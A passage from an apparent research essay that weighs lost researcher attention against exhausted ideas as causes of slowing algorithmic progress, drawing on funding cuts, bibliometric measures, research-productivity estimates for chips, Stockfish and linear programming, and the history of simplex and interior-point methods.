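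Computing has had at least one funding shock that could help test whether losing researchers slows progress. Babina and colleagues report that in 2004 the US government cut the budget that its defence research agency, DARPA, used for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, a 43% fall that meets their threshold for a shock. One official reason was that companies were already paying for more university research, which has no obvious connection with whether algorithms could still be improved. But Babina and colleagues mention the cut only as motivation and do not estimate its effects. The total also covers all of computer science, so a breakdown by subject would be needed to know how much of it supported work on algorithms.

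The military cuts of the 1970s are the more plausible cause of the long decline in the share of algorithm families that improve, because they came early enough. If the cuts reduced the number of PhDs in the 1970s, the shortage of experienced researchers would have appeared in the 1980s, just as the decline began.

This fits, but it isn't persuasive, because almost any funding cut can be matched to some later slowdown if we are free to choose the delay. Computer science was also a young and growing subject in the 1970s, so it may have gained researchers while older subjects lost them. And the cuts were American, whereas the MIT data include improvements from anywhere, so lost attention could explain the stall only if it was lost worldwide. Gross and colleagues find that the United States lost some of its lead in fields that the military had once driven, which suggests that researchers elsewhere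 kept working on them.

Machine learning could have drawn researchers away from algorithms even if progress there had not slowed. Since about 2012 it has offered computer scientists a fast-growing subject with a great deal of money, and its growth was not caused by a lack of new ideas for sorting or shortest paths. This makes it a much better case for testing whether losing researchers slows progress than approximate algorithms, which people may have taken up because exact ones had stalled.

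It came about thirty years too late to have started the decline, however, and can only have deepened it.

None of the studies above tracks researchers or students moving from algorithms, optimisation or theory into machine learning, so they don't show how many people it drew away. Xiang and colleagues come closest, since their applicants include computer scientists. The most common short move in their data is from electrical engineering into a category called computer science theory and methods. That category is broad, so the data don't show which problems these people went on to study.

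Even an exact count of departures would not show why people left, because they may have gone to machine learning for its own appeal or because progress on their old problems had stalled. Comparing specialties near to and far from machine learning could help tell which. If the distance between fields matters to computer scientists as much as it does to the biologists Myers studied, far more people should have left for machine learning from continuous optimisation, which supplies the methods for training models, than from a distant specialty such as string algorithms. If lost attention caused the recent slowdown, progress should have slowed more in optimisation than in string algorithms, relative to each specialty's record before 2012. An equal slowdown in both would mean that the pull of machine learning was not the main cause.

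## What can counts of papers, authors and citations reveal?

Publication records cover far more fields and years than funding shocks do. They should also look different for a field that lost its researchers than for one that ran out of ideas. The table shows what each explanation predicts once progress has slowed.

| Indicator | Attention explanation | Exhaustion explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Active authors | Fall before progress slows | Stay level, or fall after progress slows |
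| Newcomers | Stop coming while the field is still producing results | Stop coming once results become scarce |
| Papers per improvement | Stay about the same | Rise |
| Size of each improvement | Stays about the same | Shrinks |
| Age of cited work | Rises, because there are few new papers to cite | Rises, because the best results are old |
| Citations from other fields | Continue, partly from people who need a better method | Continue, from people who use the finished method |
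| Late rediscovery of old papers | Fairly common, and some papers contain unused improvements | Rare, or of historical interest only |

These contrasts are weaker in practice. The predictions for authors and newcomers depend on timing, and researchers may leave because they expect a slowdown that hasn't happened yet. The number of newcomers is a better early signal than the total number of authors, since established authors can keep publishing for decades.

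It also matters whether an analyst counts a topic's authors and papers or measures their share of a larger subject. In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) used software to sort the abstracts of more than 300,000 economics papers from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics, each defined by words that tend to occur together. For 62 of the topics, the share of papers rose to a single peak and then declined. Five topics only declined, eight only grew, and the other 15 recovered after a decline.

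Aghion and his co-authors think the typical curve shows researchers picking the easy ideas in a topic first. But the shares have a fixed total, so new topics would lower the shares of old ones even if the old ones had plenty of ideas left. The number of papers on a typical topic kept growing after its share had peaked, and citations per paper didn't fall. An algorithmic field could likewise shrink as a share of computer science while more people than ever worked on it.

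Papers per improvement is roughly the inverse of research productivity, which economists have estimated for several technologies. Both measures share a weakness, since they can stay level in an exhausted field if enough researchers leave.

The MIT data contain a crude version of this ratio. Sherry and Thompson found eight algorithms per family on average, or about 900 in total. Only 276 were the first in their family or improved its worst-case running time. That leaves roughly 630 that did neither, almost four for each of the 163 improvements. Some of their inventors probably had other aims, such as simpler code. Still, counting these algorithms by decade would be an easy way to check whether improvements became rarer because fewer people tried or because more attempts fell short.

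Improvements probably have to get smaller in most families. Liu found only four of the 113 where the best algorithm and the lower bound are in different broad classes, such as exponential and polynomial. If the conjectures behind some of the bounds are true, the other 109 can never again improve as much as the construction of optimal binary search trees did, which went from exponential time with the obvious method to O(n²) with Knuth's 1971 algorithm. This is good evidence that the biggest gains are gone, but smaller ones may be no harder to find than before.

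The age of cited work does little to distinguish lost attention from exhausted ideas, because both predict that it rises. It has also risen across science as a whole, so a rise in a stalled field is informative only if it is faster than the general one. An older workforce may partly explain the general rise. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* describes a study of 12.5 million scientists that tracked how the average age of their references changed over their careers.

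Citations from other fields are ambiguous too. Biologists may cite an algorithm because it does everything they need, or because it is too slow and they want a better one. Someone would have to read the papers to find out which.

### Papers that wait decades for readers

Late rediscovery seems to be the clearest evidence for lost attention, since the idea was in print all along. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for papers that were hardly cited for years and then became popular. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citation count in the year of publication to its count in the peak year. The longer and further the paper's citations stayed below that line, the higher they scored it.

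"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" scored 22 million papers, published over more than a century, by how late and how sharply their citations rose. It found no clear boundary between ordinary papers and neglected ones. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other fields. So an idea may lie unused because the people who need it work in a different field.

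"Sleeping beauties", papers that go almost uncited for years and then attract many citations, are rare. According to *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), a medical paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming one. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that in fields including computer science, the chance drops quickly the longer a paper goes almost uncited.

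A late surge in citations doesn't always mean that people have rediscovered an idea, either. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper, one of the top 15, is an origin of principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data with many variables. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002, but statisticians had been using the technique for decades without citing him. The papers that introduced Fisher's exact test and the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm also score highly in statistics and mathematics, though neither method was obscure. For algorithms, a better sign of lost attention would be an old paper with a faster method that later specialists had missed, much as published solutions to some of Paul Erdős's problems went unnoticed.

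### Stalls in crowded fields

A field can also stall while its author count rises. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year with their ranking the next year. In a subject that publishes 1,000 papers a year, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.25, so the leading papers change places a lot. In a subject that publishes 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74.

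In a small field, a paper that eventually joins the most-cited 0.1% typically takes nine years to get there. In the largest fields it takes less than a year, which suggests that new work is either noticed at once or not at all. Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers fall back on famous papers. Computer science theory and methods, which would cover much of the work on algorithms, is one of the ten largest subjects in their data.

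The *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* acknowledges another possible explanation, which is that a young field may try many directions, settle on a fruitful one and grow because of it. The stable list of leading papers would then be a result of success. The document reports that field size has an effect beyond that of time, but it can't rule this explanation out.

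Incentives could also keep people on familiar topics. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, argue that science stagnated because universities and funders came to judge scientists by citations. In their model, this makes researchers prefer safe, incremental projects to exploratory ones that often fail. Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026), in *Academic Bubbles*, similarly suggest that giving credit through citations may overcrowd established fields.

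These are versions of the attention explanation in which researchers stay in the field but avoid new ideas. The argument is plausible, though a model can only show that incentives could cause a stall. It may also apply less to algorithms, where anyone can check whether a new method beats the old one. The incentive to work on popular topics could still matter, because a record-breaking result on a problem few people study will bring few citations.

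### Is new work less disruptive?

The best-known evidence that science has become more incremental comes from the CD index, a measure of how far a paper displaced earlier work. To calculate it for one paper, take all the papers from the next five years that cite it or any of its references, and divide them into those that cite only the paper, those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and those that cite only its references. Then:

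CD = (only the paper − both) / (all three groups)

The index is 1 if later authors cite the paper and ignore its predecessors, and −1 if they always cite both.

In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that disruptiveness had fallen steeply. Sobkowicz puts the fall at about 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010 and 80% for patents between 1980 and 2010.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the measured decline in disruptiveness to papers for which the database lists no references. Any such paper scores exactly 1 once it is cited, because it has no listed references for later papers to cite as well. These papers were more common in the early years. Without them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. A bug in the plotting software had omitted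 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from a chart, although the averages included them. Holst and colleagues also checked 100 papers that a similar database listed with no references, and found that 93 did have some. On this view, the measured decline mostly reflects more complete recording of references over time.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that this second database was much worse than their own. About a fifth of the entries they could check were not research, and the database included books by Dr. Seuss. When they removed every paper without references from the critics' data, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. The shift towards citing older papers over the same period was 13.2 points.

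*Nature* published versions of the critique and the reply in August 2026. VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, still says that "almost the entire decline" disappears once the errors are corrected, but the published critique's title now says only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. INSEAD, Park's business school, says that the decline remains large and that more than 100 other studies have found a decline.

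The two sides disagree partly because they use different scales. Most papers score close to zero on the index, which runs from −1 to 1, so a small change in score can move a paper a long way in the rankings. Park and colleagues calculate that a rise of 0.082 would lift a middling paper to the 93rd percentile. The same decline can therefore look trivial in the average score but large in the rankings. Some decline has probably occurred, but the original figure of 90% looks much too high.

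Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that longer reference lists also bias the index. The more references a paper has, the more likely later authors are to cite one of them, which tends to lower the paper's score however original it is. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) accepts this argument but warns that correcting for longer lists could go too far, because they may be one way research becomes incremental. A study of 463,000 physics papers, listed in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), used a measure built to withstand changes in reference lists and still found a decline from about the 1960s.

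We could learn little about algorithms from even a perfectly measured decline in disruption scores. Suppose someone finds an algorithm a thousand times faster than the existing one. Of the next ten papers on the problem, six cite both algorithms to explain the advance, two cite only the new one and two cite only the old one. The new algorithm's score is (2 − 6)/10, or −0.4, so a huge improvement is classed as the opposite of disruptive.

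### How the counts mislead

Counts of papers and authors are poor measures of research effort because they also depend on success. A theorist who spends two years on a problem and finds nothing usually has nothing to publish. Suppose 100 people work on a problem, and each one's yearly chance of a publishable result drops from 50% to 10%. The number who publish each year falls from about 50 to about 10, although all 100 are still working on the problem. An analyst who counts authors will mistake this shortage of ideas for a loss of attention.

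Measuring output by counting papers can also easily lead to the opposite mistake, seeing exhaustion when researchers' output is rising. In the economics data, the number of authors grew by 4.7% a year and the number of papers by 3.2%, which over 70 years cuts papers per author by almost two thirds. But Aghion and colleagues found that these authors were publishing more and more in journals outside the sample. Their total output, including that work, rose.

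Publication habits change too. Harrison's *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* examined 5,186 papers from 12 long-running AI journals and conferences, and 1,422 widely cited preprints, from 1983 to 2023. Team sizes and reference lists grew, and grew faster among the preprints. Harrison took this as a sign that researchers now need to know more before they can contribute. A reader objected that students now have to publish more, and that joining each other's papers is an easy way to do that. Harrison then conceded that the original wording was too strong.

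The objection seems right, or at least the trend can't be a sign of a stall, because AI was advancing quickly for much of this period. Park and colleagues also cite studies that found AI becoming more disruptive. If a measure of difficulty rises in one of the fastest-moving fields in computing, a similar rise in a slow field is little evidence of a stall.

Field boundaries also move. Chavalarias and Cointet (2013), in *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, traced how fields split and merge. A search for a field's old name can therefore miss people who still do the same work. Changes in what databases cover also distort the counts. Sobkowicz attributes part of the recent growth in scientific output to wider coverage and the inclusion of preprints and conference papers.

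Finally, companies don't publish everything. Algorithm Wiki, a website built around the MIT data, credits universities and large private laboratories such as IBM's with leading progress on published algorithms. If a company hires the specialists on a problem and keeps their results secret, they and their improvements stop appearing in the published record, so the problem looks abandoned even if work on it is going well.

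### A test on algorithm families

Algorithms have one big advantage over most subjects, which is that progress doesn't have to be inferred from citations. A study could take each algorithm family in each year and record whether anyone published a method with a better worst-case running time. It could then fit an equation based on the Jones law:

log(rate) = a + λ log(authors) − b × (past improvements) + c × log(gap)

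The rate is the expected number of improvements per year. When improvements are rare, it nearly equals the chance of an improvement in a given year. Authors are the people who worked on the problem in the preceding few years. The gap is the number of steps the best algorithm needs divided by the lower bound, at a fixed input size such as one million.

Lambda has the same meaning as before. The constant b measures how much each past improvement reduces the chance of another, and c measures whether problems with more room left improve more often. The constant a sets the general level and can differ between families.

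Suppose a family has a 4% yearly chance of improvement and then loses three quarters of its authors. With λ = 0.5, the chance falls to 2%. If the family had instead kept its authors and improved twice, the chance would also have fallen to about 2% with b = 0.35. One family's record might not be enough to tell these cases apart. But among many families, some will have lost authors without improving and others will have improved without losing authors, so λ and b can be estimated separately.

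A family should leave the sample once its best algorithm matches the lower bound known today, even if nobody knew of that bound at the time. Otherwise, families like edit distance, whose limit went unproved for 47 years, would make research effort look useless.

Lost attention can explain the slowdown only if λ is clearly above zero and the number of authors fell far enough. Among families that Liu doesn't class as optimal, the rate of improvement fell by nearly half between the 1970s and the 2010s, from at least 34% per decade to about 20%. If lost attention caused all of that fall, the number of authors per unsolved family must have dropped by nearly half with λ = 1, or by about 70% with λ = 0.5.

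Li and colleagues put the share of optimal families at around half, not 64%. With their figure, the required falls in authors are even larger, about 63% and 86%. If the count showed no such fall, lost attention could explain at most part of the stall, unless the newer authors were much less able.

A b clearly above zero would support exhaustion, because past improvements would then make the next one less likely even with the same number of authors. A large c would also support exhaustion if most of the remaining gaps are small. If the estimates of λ, b and c were all near zero and the rate still fell over time, neither explanation would fit well, and the most likely reason would be an inaccurate count of authors. Errors in that count tend to push λ towards zero, which would make attention look less important than it is.

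The constant b is hard to estimate because some problems are easier than others. Easy problems collect many improvements and keep improving, so comparing different families could hide real exhaustion. Comparing each family only with its own past creates the opposite error, a false appearance of exhaustion. A family with exactly one improvement had it when its count of past improvements was zero and had none after the count rose to one, so its chance of improving always seems to drop. The usual compromise is to assume that difficulty follows some statistical distribution across families and to estimate the spread of that distribution from the data.

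Authors also respond to expected progress, so a positive λ could mean that people gather where success is near. The roughly 72 families that Liu classes as optimal offer a way to check this. Matrix chain multiplication, for example, reached O(n log n) in the early 1980s, but nobody proved this optimal until 1991. Families like this would show how quickly researchers leave a problem when there is nothing left to find but nobody has proved it yet.

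If authors left the still-open problems at a similar pace after the last improvement, they could have left because attempts were failing. Lost attention would be a more likely cause of the stall if they left well before improvements stopped, or just as machine learning began to grow rapidly.

Most of the data already exist. The MIT group has each algorithm's date, running time and authors, and Liu collected the lower bounds. The data lack a yearly count of everyone who worked on each problem, including those who failed. Researchers could start with papers that cite the algorithms for each problem, have specialists discard papers that only use those algorithms, and add doctoral theses. Interviews or grant applications might reveal some of the unpublished failures.

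With 163 improvements, the test should distinguish a λ of 0.5 from zero. If the number of authors typically varies by a factor of about three, the standard error is roughly 0.08. It rises to 0.13 if the number of authors and past improvements have a correlation of 0.8. The test would be much weaker for the most recent slowdown, because only about eight families had an improvement in the 2010s.

Researchers may have turned from reducing running time to saving memory, so it would also be worth repeating the test for memory use. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, calculate yearly improvement in memory use much as Sherry and Thompson do for speed. Li and colleagues report that about 80% of the problems saw minimal improvement in memory use, so a shift to saving memory probably doesn't explain the missing progress in speed.

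## What do estimates of the returns to research effort show?

Testing the two explanations on algorithm families would require a yearly count of the researchers working on each family, which does not yet exist. Economists have built such counts for several other technologies and used them to estimate how progress responds to research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known result, that steady progress in computer chips from 1971 to 2014 took an 18-fold rise in research effort.

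The 18-fold rise in research effort is calculated from spending rather than a count of researchers. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average pay of male college graduates. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, so it reflects spending on laboratories and materials as well as people. They included early firms such as Fairchild because leaving them out would have understated the effort in 1971. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the total that year, and counting Intel alone would give a 347-fold rise.

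Lost attention doesn't easily explain this record, since chips gained researchers throughout. Duplication doesn't explain it well either. If λ were 0.5, so that the extra researchers often duplicated each other's work, an 18-fold rise in effort should still have made chips improve about four times as fast. Improvements almost certainly got harder to find, because β could be zero only if λ were zero too, which would mean that all the extra researchers contributed nothing.

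Chip improvements became harder to find, but slowly relative to how far chips advanced. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the period, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. Assuming steady growth, r is about 5, and β is about 0.2 if λ is 1. The 18-fold fall in research productivity came over a roughly three-million-fold improvement, so it doesn't by itself show that the field was running out of ideas.

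### Why a stalled algorithm is a different case

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had declined almost everywhere they looked. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and by a factor of 41 for the US economy as a whole since the 1930s. The 41-fold decline comes mostly from a 23-fold rise in research effort, with slower growth accounting for less than a factor of two.

Progress in algorithms has clearly slowed, but the amount of research effort is unknown, so research productivity may or may not have fallen. The chip data show that ideas can get harder to find in a field that never lacked money, but that doesn't tell us much about a problem that few people still work on.

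Neglected fields might even show the opposite result. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because effort rose so sharply, since each discovery makes the next one harder. By that reasoning, people who abandoned a problem early would have left more of its ideas unused. This is encouraging only if they left for a reason other than difficulty.

The standard estimation methods also assume a growing field. The simplest one divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort to get r. Suppose an algorithm's efficiency grows by 1% a year while the number of researchers working on it falls by 3% a year. The formula gives an r of −1/3, which would mean that adding researchers makes the algorithm slower.

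A more careful regression has a different problem. Erdil and colleagues explain that it uses the logarithm of the growth rate, and zero has no logarithm. The method therefore fails when the data include years without any improvement, which make up most of a stall.

### What the US data can and can't show

Erdil and colleagues re-estimated r for the US economy using Bloom and colleagues' data. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity (output relative to the workers and machines used) rose by 1.41% a year, while research effort rose by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues reported. A fuller model that allows for random variation gives about 0.25, provided λ is above zero. With an r of 0.25, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 19%.

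But r is the ratio of λ to β, and the data give little information about either one separately. Effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data are only about as useful as three for separating λ from β. An r of 0.25 fits a λ of 1 and a β of 4 as well as it fits a λ of 0.5 and a β of 2. The best fit has a λ of 1.3 and a β of 5.4, with standard errors of 0.8 and 2.5.

Exhausted ideas (a high β) and duplicated work (a low λ) both give a low r, so a low r alone isn't enough to identify the cause of a stall. In two surveys of earlier estimates, cited by Erdil and colleagues, Neves and Sequeira found only mild diminishing returns as knowledge accumulates but fairly strong ones from having more researchers work at the same time. If those surveys are right, economists who assume that λ is 1 have been attributing some of the effects of duplicated work to exhausted ideas.

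The US data don't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that measured effort has no effect on progress. Adding effort to the model improved its fit, but if effort had no effect, chance alone would produce an improvement that large about 13% of the time. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research effort slowed progress.

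Research may still raise productivity despite this finding. Two lines that rise smoothly for decades would look much the same whether or not one caused the other, and research spending may be a poor measure of the work that raises productivity. But the finding undermines the usual inference, because if measured effort had no effect, its 18-fold or 23-fold rise would provide no evidence about whether ideas had become harder to find. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes that more researchers drove US productivity growth must have other grounds for it.

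### Chess, where the data are better

The best software data come from Stockfish, a chess program. Its developers measure how much stronger each version is, and Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into computing time. A gain of roughly 99 rating points is equivalent to halving the time the program needs. They measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, where developers try out proposed changes.

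The number of tests rose and fell enough for Erdil and colleagues to estimate the two exponents separately. They estimate a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, both several standard errors above zero. Doubling the number of tests makes Stockfish improve about 31% faster, and each doubling of its efficiency makes further improvement about 28% slower.

So both explanations partly apply to chess. Progress would slow if developers ran fewer tests, and it also slows as the program gets better. If developers kept testing at the same rate, the rate of improvement would halve by the time Stockfish was about 4.3 times as efficient. Preventing that slowdown would take nearly six times as many tests.

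The resulting estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1. The evidence that testing matters is fairly good. If testing had no effect, including it in the model would improve the fit this much by chance about 0.4% of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and checked it against the rest. The later results were about 16 times as likely under the version with an effect of testing as under the version without one.

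The number of tests doesn't directly measure the number of researchers, though, and developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. Erdil and colleagues had no way to correct for this.

Stockfish also shows how inaccurate the simple method can be. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, about three times the fitted value of 0.83. Doubling the number of tests would eventually make the program more than five times as efficient if r were 2.4, but less than twice as efficient if r were 0.83. The division works well only when effort rises steadily and progress responds strongly to it, and neither was true for Stockfish.

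### One growth rate per field

Of the other four fields that Erdil and colleagues studied, two are closer to traditional algorithms. SAT solvers are programs that try to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients, when the goal and all the limits are linear. The other two fields, computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), belong to machine learning.

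| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Middle estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |

Each row rests on a single average growth rate and a count of authors from OpenAlex, a database of research papers. That is too little data to fit the model in the ordinary way, so Erdil and colleagues started from a very wide range of possible values and used the data to narrow it. Their 90% range for r before using any data was 0.03 to 37.5, so even one growth rate was enough to narrow it.

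The data gave much less information about λ and β. For SAT solvers, the 90% range for λ runs from 0.39 to 11.3, compared with 0.08 to 12.7 before any data. At the bottom of that range, extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, and at the top, doubling their number would make progress more than 2,000 times as fast. In its summary of the work, Epoch AI puts more weight on the Stockfish estimate than on any of these four.

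The SAT figure is also weaker than it looks, because Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time instead of measuring it directly. They relied on a 2020 paper which concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and they assumed that hardware efficiency had doubled every two years. SAT is the only field in the table whose whole range lies above 1, and that result depends on this rough assumption.

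Neither SAT solving nor linear programming was short of researchers. The growth rates imply that the number of authors rose by about 8% a year for SAT solvers and 7% for linear programming, or more than fourfold in both over the two decades. The estimates therefore describe returns when effort grows, and applying them to a field that researchers have left assumes that the same exponents hold when effort shrinks.

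The author counts are also broad. Many people who write about linear programming probably apply it to problems in transport or manufacturing and never try to make it faster. If the number of these users grew faster than the number of people improving the algorithms, the true r is higher than the estimate. Epoch AI points out that faster computers let researchers explore more complicated algorithms, so authors may be getting credit for progress that depended on better machines.

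Even a perfect estimate of r would show only how much progress extra research effort eventually produces, not why progress slowed. A single growth rate for the whole period doesn't show whether it slowed. Linear programming software became about nine times as efficient in 20 years, and the calculation would give much the same r if nearly all of that gain had come in the first ten.

The model's predictions are therefore also imprecise for a field whose number of researchers stops growing. Suppose linear programming is improving at its average rate of 11% a year, and its number of researchers then stays constant for 20 years. At the end of that period, it would still be improving by about 7% a year if β is 0.25, the low end of its 90% range, but by only about 1% a year if β is 4.95, the high end. The data are consistent with both outcomes, though most people would call the field healthy in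 the first case and stalled in the second.

### Counting the wrong effort

Critics have challenged the claim that ideas are getting harder to find in several ways, including by disputing how research effort is measured. According to Erdil and colleagues, Guzey and colleagues argued in a 2021 critique that the results, particularly for chips, do not hold under reasonable changes in which research is counted.

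The medical results in the 2017 working paper show how much this choice can matter. Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved from cancer with the amount of cancer research. Using the same patients and years of life, they found that research productivity fell between 1975 and 2006 by a factor of 1.2 if they counted every publication on cancer, and by a factor of 4.8 if they counted only publications on clinical trials. Research productivity also rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, so a field may get easier for a while, which a constant β can't represent.

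For chips, Bloom and colleagues tried five other ways of adding up research spending. Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 under the most cautious method and 352 under the least cautious. Every version shows a large decline, so disagreement over which firms to include is unlikely to explain it. The comparison is less help against the criticism that company research budgets are the wrong measure altogether, since every version starts from them. Erdil and colleagues think this criticism is more serious because they failed to find a clear effect of effort in the US data.

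### Less able researchers

Ekerdt and Wu object, as described earlier, that average ability fell as the number of researchers grew. They estimated this decline from earnings data, and their 2026 appendix adds evidence from test scores. They compared Americans in two long-running surveys, begun in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test, while other workers' scores showed no such change.

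If this is right, part of the decline in research productivity is temporary. Researchers' average ability falls while the share of people in research is rising, but this effect ends when the share levels off. After correcting for this effect, Ekerdt and Wu predict long-run economic growth 1.85 times as high as in the usual models.

Bloom and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They measure effort by dividing research spending by the average graduate's wage, so a researcher who earns half as much counts for half as much, and hiring weaker people should raise measured effort by less. This works only if the average graduate's ability stays constant. They concede that it may fall as more people go to college. Average pay would then rise too slowly, which would exaggerate the growth in effort. They repeated their calculations using GDP per person in place of graduate pay and got similar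 results.

Both sides can be partly right. If the average ability of chip researchers fell by 49%, as it did for American researchers in general, effective effort rose about ninefold instead of 18-fold. That is a big correction, but each unit of effort would still have produced much less than before.

### More patents, less growth

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) question whether economic growth is a fair measure of ideas. They used census records to link patents to every private American firm with employees, and examined separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents still produce growth.

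Patents per dollar of research, after inflation, rose between 1977 and 2016. According to the magazine Asterisk, the 2025 version of the study put the increase at 50%, but with so much variation between firms that there may have been no increase at all. Among companies listed on the stock market, the number fell, which helps explain why earlier studies found a decline. Those studies missed a growing share of inventions. Manufacturing firms produced 73% of breakthrough patents in the 1970s and only 12% by the 2010s. (A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.)

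Fort and colleagues also found that firms' patenting now rises more with research spending. A firm that spent 10% more on research tended to produce about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the 2010s. As Fort and colleagues acknowledge, these figures don't prove that the spending caused the patents, because a firm with good prospects may increase both. The figures are also for individual firms, so they would leave out duplication between firms, which λ is meant to include.

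Fort and colleagues found that firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link did not weaken over time. They suggest that growth slowed because firms may benefit less from each other's ideas than they used to, not because patents became less valuable. *Asterisk* attributes the slow growth to markets in which less productive companies keep their customers, and also reports that the stock-market value of an average patent has fallen.

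Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they write that a more accurate title for their paper would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Fort and colleagues count inventions. A country can produce more inventions per dollar while each one adds a smaller percentage to a larger economy.

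*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), which also uses US census data, offers another explanation. It found that the returns to research in manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, and concluded that new ideas were making rivals' technology obsolete more quickly. Each firm gained from its research, but the gains didn't last, so overall productivity could stagnate even as research became more effective.

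These arguments are strongest for the economy as a whole and much weaker for algorithms. A new method that needs half as many steps counts as an improvement even if no company adopts it, so sluggish markets can't make progress look smaller than it is. Rivalry can't cancel the progress either, because the number of steps the best known method needs never goes up.

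## What happened when researchers came back to a stalled algorithmic field?

Estimates of r average over many years, so they can't show what happens when a stalled field regains its researchers. Under the model, a revival should last if the field only lacked researchers and fade if its ideas were running out. Linear programming, neural networks and integer factoring all had quiet periods that ended. Computer chess never really stalled, but it is a useful comparison because its research effort is unusually well documented and it made a sudden jump in 2020.

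### Linear programming

George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 treats the allowed plans as a many-sided solid and moves from corner to corner, looking for a better plan at each step. Dantzig and a small team at the RAND Corporation turned it into working programs in the 1950s. The largest problems these programs could handle grew from 45 constraints in 1953 to about 1,000 in the early 1960s, according to Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012). More improvements followed in the early 1970s, but the basic methods then stayed much the same until the mid-1980s.

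Interest in optimisation "flowered" in the 1970s as people found new uses for it, according to Bixby's *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015). But programmers put much of their effort into tuning the same methods for particular machines, and by the mid-1980s most specialists thought the simplex method had little room left to improve.

The revival began in 1984, when Narendra Karmarkar published a linear programming method that cuts through the interior of the solid formed by the feasible solutions. Leonid Khachiyan had already found a polynomial-time method in 1979, but it was too slow in practice. Karmarkar's method had a better running-time guarantee and was practical. AT&T tried to sell a system based on it and largely failed. Other researchers noticed a connection between Karmarkar's method and earlier work by Fiacco and McCormick, and by about 1991 they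 had used that connection to build a better interior method.

People also went back to simplex, and many of their improvements didn't depend on Karmarkar's idea. One of the main advances was using the dual simplex method, a variant that Lemke had proposed in 1954, as a general-purpose solver. Until then, programs had used it almost entirely to help with integer programming, in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers.

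Bixby measured the gains using successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial program first released in 1988. By 2004, better algorithms had made it about 3,300 times as fast on the same machine, doubling its speed every 16 months. Faster machines sped it up by another factor of 1,600. Bixby was measuring his own products, since he helped create CPLEX and its rival Gurobi. But *The Age of Optimization*, a 1994 article, also concluded that algorithms had contributed as much as computers over the previous decade.

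Measuring from the first version of CPLEX may exaggerate the gain, because a new program isn't necessarily as good as the best existing one. In a comparison from the mid-1980s, a program for personal computers took 166 times as long as IBM's mainframe program. The mainframe was only about 15 times as fast, which leaves an elevenfold gap in software. If the first CPLEX was equally far behind, the gain over the best existing program was about 300-fold, still a huge improvement for a method that people had thought finished.

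The 3,300-fold figure also isn't for simplex alone, since Bixby took the fastest of three methods on each problem. But in his separate tests on integer programming, one release was about 5.5 times as fast as its predecessor, which he credits to the dual simplex method.

This is fairly strong evidence that simplex had stalled for lack of the right kind of attention. Bixby's measure removes the direct effect of better computers, but they probably also helped indirectly by letting researchers test their ideas on larger problems.

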